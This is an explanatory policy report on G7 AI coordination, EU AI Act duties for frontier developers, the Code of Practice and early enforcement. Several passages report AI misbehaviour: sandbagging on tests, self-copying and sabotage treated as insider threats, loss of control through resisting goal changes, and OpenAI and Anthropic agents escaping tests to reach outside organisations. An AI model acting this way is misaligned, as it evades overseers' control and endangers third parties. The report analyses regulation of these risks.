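Finance is a sensible place to start because banks share much of their software and are closely connected, so a flaw that a model finds at one could expose many others. The finance officials also followed up, meeting in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis to see who would do what. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), the G7 had not set a date. An exercise like this can reveal, for instance, that two central banks each expect the other to warn the markets, but it does not reduce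 the chance that a model causes a real crisis.

Tanner and colleagues point out that none of the leaders' texts mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, although the digital ministers had praised its reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" less than three weeks earlier. The omission may be innocent, since the leaders' paragraph was mostly about finance and the framework is for developers. It still matters somewhat because the code is voluntary. Companies report partly because governments appear to value reporting, and a leaders' summit is the G7's best opportunity to show that they do.

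### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme

The leaders also discussed access to advanced models at Évian, though not in the growth statement. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that they considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Bitter describes post-summit reports of an American-led coalition built on such a programme, and writes that Macron expected progress within weeks.

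At his closing press conference, Macron (2026) described a different, broader plan in which democracies would build a "platform" to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about the security risks. He said the leaders had agreed on this, that ministers would meet in September to finalise it, and that several leaders would also meet.

The two ideas would solve different problems. A trusted-partners scheme would govern who may use American models, and Washington could run it alone. Macron's platform would set safety standards for developers everywhere, and its members would have to agree on them. An ally that helped write those standards could still lose access to American models if the Commerce Department sent another letter, and an ally with access might have no say over safety.

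Neither idea had a firm public form by the autumn. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). A month later the digital ministers were considering something smaller, a group to coordinate the G7's own work. Akinai's detailed account of the October statement does not mention trusted partners. Fable returned to general release, and Anthropic launched version 5.2 in November, but a company's decision to sell its product gives allies no assurance against another order.

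### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on the May declaration and the summit. Akinai's account relies on a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. All the G7 members, including the United States, took part in the discussion of AI security, as did the OECD. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for a separate item on protecting children.

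The statement covers risks from weak cybersecurity and from unintended behaviour that could lead to "loss of control scenarios". It also covers misuse for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, but still does not mention nuclear weapons. Loss of control is the main addition since May, when the closest the ministers came was a reference to "design flaws".

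The ministers then discussed what developers "could" do to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of a model's life, including before release. Akinai reports no specific test, threshold or deadline. The statement describes the members' approaches as converging. The members may agree on which steps are sensible, but the EU requires many of them by law, while the United States mostly leaves them to agreements with companies.

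The statement records a need for a coordinated and converging approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents, and to sharing information about them. If a developer in California discovered that its agents had attacked a company in Tokyo, the American government might hear first, and Japan would want to know within hours. A common approach would need to settle what counts as an incident, who tells whom, and how to protect details that could help another attacker. The ministers agreed at most that these questions need joint answers.

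The G7 statement favours using existing bodies and does not propose a new one. Developers and independent experts would take part voluntarily. The bodies it lists are national institutes, the Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework, and the standards organisations ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. A standards organisation could turn a sound testing method from the Network into a specification that companies worldwide use, though this usually takes several years.

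The most concrete idea is a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of financial authorities;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

A serious incident could involve all four. If a model found a flaw in widely used banking software, the cybersecurity agencies would want to fix it quietly, financial supervisors would want to know which banks were exposed, and diplomats would want to know whether another state was already using it. A high-level group could bring them together quickly, and the statement mentions serious, fast-moving developments as one reason to have it. But the group is only one of several options for improving coordination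 that members "were able to consider", in the wording Akinai reports.

### What a chair's statement commits members to

A chair's statement does not legally bind the other members and commits them to very little politically. The presidency writes it as its own record of a meeting, and other governments do not have to endorse each sentence. The G7 often uses this form. For example, *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (Khoury and MacSween, 2025), the published summary of the group's 2025 meeting, carries only the names of its two Canadian co-chairs.

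The May declaration was not legally binding either, but it opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", so each government put its name to the whole text. The October statement was worded more carefully. It says that the French presidency recognised the risks of frontier models as inherently global, and that the ministers "discussed" measures and "considered" options. If the United States refused next year to share information about an incident, its allies could not accuse it of breaking the October statement, only point out that it had been present.

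A presidency may choose this form because members cannot agree on a joint text or because a short online meeting leaves no time to negotiate one. It isn't clear which applied in October. Either way, the references to loss of control and to measures before release are better evidence of what the ministers were willing to discuss than of what their governments would sign.

Members can do some of the work without a joint text. At the October meeting, Japan's minister offered to cooperate with other members on risk assessment and information sharing. On 5 November, Japanese and French officials met in Tokyo with AI security on the agenda, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Japan–France ICT Policy Dialogue Held in Tokyo* (2026).

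### The case for and against the G7

The main argument for the G7 is that it is small and includes the country where most of the leading developers work. Its eight participants, counting the EU, can discuss problems in depth and share intelligence about an attack that they would never give to all 193 UN members. They also have many of the largest central banks and some of the most capable cybersecurity agencies.

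Kirton argues that the United States needs this cooperation too, because it cannot protect its own networks or stay ahead of China without help from its allies, and because its companies would rather follow one approach than eight sets of national rules. He wrote this on the eve of the lunch, and later events support him only in part. The Americans did join the talks in June and October. But neither the growth statement nor the reported October text contains a promise to consult allies before restricting a model again, which would have been the best evidence that the Americans felt they needed them.

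The same membership is also the G7's main weakness. The group works by consensus, so the government with the most influence over frontier developers can block any text that would constrain them. *G7 France*, a publication on the Évian summit, points to the gap between the American approach to AI and the EU's more regulatory one, and to differing priorities on security and sovereignty. Members can usually agree on a text despite such differences by adding words like "as appropriate", which make it less precise. The G7 also had no procedure that obliged the United States to consult the other members before the June order, so they could only raise it over lunch afterwards.

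The G7 presidency changes every year, which makes it hard to finish projects. Canada emphasised prosperity while France emphasised security, and each new host can neglect its predecessor's project. The Hiroshima AI Process has lasted through three changes of presidency, probably because the OECD's permanent staff run its reporting framework. A high-level group would have no such support unless the members provided it.

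China's absence limits what even a united G7 could achieve. Chinese developers release powerful open-weight models that people in G7 countries can download, and a G7 understanding with American companies would not cover them. Bitter sees this as the question of legitimacy that Évian left unanswered. The G7 can talk to China, as it did on 11 June, when its members held a video summit with China and others on global economic imbalances. Macron called it the first such meeting in more than 20 years. A similar call about AI incidents would be possible in principle, but it would be awkward to combine with Macron's platform, since he wants democracies to work together partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes.

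On this evidence, the G7 is better suited to coordinating governments in a crisis than to writing rules for developers. Crisis coordination needs trust and fast contact between the right people, which a small group of countries can provide without a treaty. Even this more modest role depends on the next host, the United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027 and will have the most say over whether the high-level group ever meets.

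## What does EU law require of frontier developers?

The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document that model, wherever the company is based. The few companies that provide the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act covers these extra duties in four short clauses, and the 40-page safety chapter of the EU code describes how a developer can meet them.

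### What every provider must do

A company is a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Supplying a model includes selling online access to it or offering it as a free download. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying a model there.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. They rely mainly on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. There are exceptions. For example,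 a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

Providers of general-purpose models have four duties under *Article 53*, on the European Commission's AI Act site:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
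- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose developers publish the parameters and information on the model's design and use. This exemption does not cover models that present systemic risk.

### The extra duties for the most advanced models

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy that this non-profit keeps online, gives providers of such models four more duties:

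- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that these four duties did not change.

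The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The leading models of late 2026 were all released after 2 August 2025, so they get no extra time. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

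### How the compute threshold works

In principle, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before the model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training takes more than 10^25 operations in total.

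A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly six operations for every token. About two of them produce the model's prediction, and about four work out how to correct it. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

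6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25

This model is above the threshold, so its provider would have to notify the Commission. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on the same data would come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. But the count is cumulative, so if the developer later trained the smaller model on another 2 trillion tokens, the total would rise to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers close to the threshold to keep counting throughout a model's life.

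A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so they usually know before training begins whether a model will cross it. The Commission expects them to estimate the training compute at that point and report it to two significant figures, with an explanation of the method. The AI Office may therefore learn about a frontier model months before the public does.

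According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 6 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Most companies that adapt a frontier model for their own use therefore take on none of these duties.

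In 2024, training a model at the threshold cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had done it, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Chips and training methods have improved since then. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would need it.

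The European Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it had not done so by July 2026. The threshold is still 10^25 in the version of the law on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

### Contesting the classification, and models below the line

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risk. It must submit its arguments with its notification and bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is probably that the model is well behind the frontier. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so a model that would have led the field in 2024 might not qualify in 2026. The provider can support this argument with benchmark scores, or with forecast scores if training is not finished.

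The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it regards them as part of how the provider manages a risk that is still there. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments for exclusion. If it accepts the arguments, the provider is free of those duties from then on, but must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

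The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters because a developer with a much more efficient training method could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used.

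The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models that present systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets.

### What signing the code gives a provider

The EU code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all providers, and the safety and security chapter covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a provider signs.

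The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company that signs the code can still be found in breach of the Act. Companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that the Commission requests from a standards body, have firmer protection because the Act presumes that they comply on every point the standard covers. Companies can rely on the code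 until such a standard exists.

A company that does not sign the code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The company might present its own safety policies and explain how they meet each duty in Article 55. It can use methods that the code does not mention, but it has to build the case itself and doesn't know in advance what the Commission will consider adequate.

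### The safety framework

Under the safety chapter, a provider first writes a safety and security framework, a document that describes how it will manage systemic risk across all its models. The framework has to specify:

- when the company will run quick, often automated tests during a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training;
- which levels of risk it recognises, and what safeguards each level requires;
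- when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who is responsible for what.

The forecast is unusual because it gives the AI Office a company's own estimate of when a more dangerous model will arrive. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the company has to justify it.

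The company must also review the framework regularly and record in each review any time it did not follow the framework. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions. The first of the main deadlines below is in the Act, and the others are in the code.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the provider learns that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold |
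| Complete the framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release in the EU |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after completing it |
| Finish a full risk assessment | Before release |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
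| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

Because notification can come before training starts, a new entrant may have to finish its framework while its first frontier model is still in training.

### Identifying and analysing risks

Next, the provider lists the systemic risks its model could create. Some of this is open-ended. The provider considers possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. Four risks are always on the list:

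- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier or much worse.
- Loss of control: the model escapes human direction, for example by improving itself or resisting changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

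For each risk, the provider writes and analyses scenarios of how the harm might occur. It gathers background information, such as past incidents and the capabilities of rival models, and tests its own model. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. After release, it keeps monitoring the model for new evidence.

The code requires providers to use testing methods that make a model less likely to appear safer than it is. This can happen if testers don't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or if the model notices the test and deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Providers must put at least as much effort into drawing out a dangerous ability as a real attacker would, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, which should discourage companies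 from leaving them until the last week before a launch.

Risk estimates can be much looser. A provider may give one as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". Requiring exact numbers would probably not help much, since nobody has good data on how often AI models contribute to biological attacks. But two companies could test equally dangerous models, one could call the risk "moderate" and the other "critical", and both would be following the code.

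### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The provider then decides whether it can go ahead. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one higher than the model has reached. For cyber offence, a company might set one tier at finding known types of flaw in small programs and the next at breaking into a well-defended network without human help.

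The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why its method keeps risk at an acceptable level. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after testing, or someone gets around the safeguards.

The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, or keeping the model off the market. It must then repeat the assessment.

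The commitment to set criteria for acceptable risk is the most important in the Safety and Security chapter, and it leaves the most to the company. The chapter sets no common limit, so each company writes and applies its own criteria. The criteria can't be vague, however, and the company must show them, with its reasons, to the AI Office, which can compare them with those of other companies. A provider whose risk tiers were much more permissive than its competitors' would have to explain why.

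The code also defines some of its vaguer terms. It uses "appropriate" throughout, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose, through best practice or something better. "Best practice" means the method that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. A company could not easily call an outdated test appropriate if most of its rivals had adopted a better one. The weakness of this approach is that the standard depends on the industry, so it will not rise much if all the leading companies are careless about the same thing.

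### Safeguards and security

Safeguards must be strong enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. The code suggests several, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Providers can choose among them but must consider how they release the model. A filter on users' requests, for example, offers little protection for an open-weight model.

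The code's security rules are among its most concrete. Each provider sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and a standard outside attacker, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Government intelligence services, which can spend far more, are not on the standard list, but a provider must add any other attackers it expects.

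To meet the security goal, a company has to keep a register of every device that stores the model's parameters. It also has to encrypt the parameters in storage and transit, limit access to them, and review access permissions at least every six months. Insider threats include AI models themselves, so the company must isolate models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage the company's systems. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

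These security rules stop applying when a provider publishes the model's parameters, since there is no longer anything to steal. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, but it means each powerful open-weight release can lower the security required of other companies' models.

### The model report

Before release, the provider records the results in a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, how the provider tested it, what the tests found and what safeguards are in place. The provider must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. A provider might write that its reasoning depends on users being unable to remove a certain filter. If someone then found a way to remove it, the provider would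 have to update the report.

Providers must include in their report at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can then look for problems that a summary might not show, such as a model failing a test only because of a software fault. The report also covers how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. Providers generally have to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

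The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. A provider that submits it on the day of release has followed the code, even if officials then need weeks to read it. Companies publish only a summary of the report, without sensitive details, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### External evaluation and its exceptions

As well as testing a model themselves, providers must have qualified outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk. The outsiders must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. They should get enough time, information and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Without that version, they may learn only how well the model refuses requests.

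The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must see no materially new way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model that had improved at hacking but not at biology could still need an outside cyber evaluation but not a biological one.

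An earlier model that hasn't gone through the full process can still serve as the point of comparison if it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, the company knows it well, and the company has no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Presumably few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so an exception like this was hard to avoid. But it is easier to abuse than the first, because a provider has some influence over how attractive the job is to evaluators. The provider must explain in its model report which exception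 it used and why it applied.

After release, providers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, though similarly safe models are again exempt. Providers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

### Responsibility inside the company

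The code also requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole process is adequate. A company can comply, for example, by giving oversight to a board committee, management to executives such as the head of research, monitoring to a chief risk officer, and checking to an internal auditor. The risk officer must not also run research or product development, because they would then have to judge risks their own team had created.

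Boards have to make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Providers also commit to a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to verify. Suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

### How experts drafted the code, and who objected

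The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the safety chapter. More than 1,000 stakeholders took part in the process, which began in September 2024, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. Participants had until 30 March to respond to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

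Industry groups objected to the burden and the timing. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. He acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler, but he also criticized the copyright rules. He said the late publication had left companies uncertain and that they needed more time.

Civil society and safety groups, by contrast, complained that the drafters gave in too often to technology companies. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, said that late changes had removed provisions on public transparency and weakened those on assessing and reducing risk. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted. They believed the code narrowed the Act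 and, as industry also argued, created legal uncertainty. Benifei added that companies had no excuse not to comply, because they had won important concessions.

The final text supports at least part of the complaint about transparency, since the public gets a summary only where this is "necessary", and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. The strength of the complaint about burden depends on who has to follow the chapter. A full risk process is a modest cost for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could be a heavy one for a smaller developer whose ordinary model passes 10^25 operations. Small firms may, however, submit less detailed reports.

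The chairs and vice-chairs responded to both sides in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world. To limit the burden, they urged the Commission to apply the rules only to the true frontier, by raising the threshold or giving companies a fast way to contest their classification. They also wanted the chapter updated regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. To address gaps that a code could not fill, they asked for a whistleblower channel and many more technical staff at the AI Office.

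The chairs were judging their own work, but others also considered it significant. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggested it might shape expectations elsewhere.

### Who has signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The European Commission had listed 28 in April, but over the summer eight came off the list, among them Accexible and Lawise, and one joined it. None of the eight is a known frontier developer, so the change makes little difference to frontier risk. The safety chapter is relevant to only a few of the 21 signatories.

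xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but on frontier risk it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. The EU has thus obtained commitments from both xAI and Mistral, neither of which has reported under the G7 code.

Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025, and is still not on the list. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on it either. If these companies put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, they have the same four duties as the signatories and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

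## How is the EU enforcing its rules, and where do they stop?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but had not announced a fine or restricted a model. Its most prominent inquiries concern AI agents that broke out of tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

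### What the Commission can do

According to the law firm Orrick (2024), only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sorts the Commission's powers by article of the Act. They are listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
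| Request information | 91 | Ask for a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Require mitigation | 93 | Tell a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk |
| Restrict or recall | 93 | Limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

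The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the provider has broken no safety rule. Before using Article 93, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

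*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask a company to give evaluators access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it looks at their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the people best qualified to do the work.

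In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Fines take longer. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Steps such as an information request restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

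Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. A simple majority of the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which the chairs of the EU code had asked for in 2025.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

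The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the duties of frontier developers or the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them. It mostly affected other parts of the Act, postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

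For these developers, the main change is that the AI Office now oversees the products they build on their own models. Centralising this oversight was one aim of the Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now enforces the rules for an AI system if the same company provides the system and the underlying model. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. National authorities generally supervise products that other companies build on those models.

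### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is a good source for the date. Some press accounts give later dates because the Commission did not confirm the requests until 1 September.

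The Commission sent companies two sets of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The number of recipients is usually given as more than 30, as in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* gives that figure for the copyright requests alone. Fewer companies probably received the safety questions, but the Commission has not published the number.

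The Commission also hasn't named the recipients. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that they were mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts can be true, since a company can build an advanced model without having been in contact with the AI Office. It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already in close contact with the Commission, received requests in August.

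*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests Virkkunen described covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. In the other set of requests, the Commission pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

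By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had reached outside organisations during tests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

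The Commission had not decided anything further by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, but the Bloomberg report concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic.

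The Commission's public statements have been more forceful than its formal steps. In September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

To fine a company over a test that went wrong, the Commission would need to show that:

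1. the model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk;
2. the company has placed it on the EU market;
3. the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not apply;
4. the company failed in one of its duties.

Both companies' leading models would normally meet the first condition. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so a company could argue that an unreleased model does not meet even this condition.

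The condition about the market is harder to meet. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. An escaped agent may reach European computers, but nobody has supplied it to a European customer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

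An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it doesn't show that the Act already regulates them. The Act covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and an agent might count as one. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to providers of models, and the Act has no clause that covers foreign models because their output is used in the EU.

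The Commission would have an easier case if the company was already selling the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the two OpenAI models that escaped as the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already supplying that version in Europe, it could hardly claim that it was testing an unreleased product. The other model might still fall outside the Act.

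Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and Scannell considers its meaning very clear. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents did reach real companies. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape probably doesn't qualify.

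The Commission also argues that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted something similar when they signed the EU code, which commits them to assess risks during development and continue only if those risks are acceptable. On this view, once a company releases a model, the AI Office can examine how the company managed the model's risks beforehand. The companies could reply that the testing exclusion would then cover very little.

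The lifecycle argument also does not help with a model that never reaches the market, because the Act may never have applied to it. The EU code cannot extend the Act to such a model, since the code is only a way of complying with the Act.

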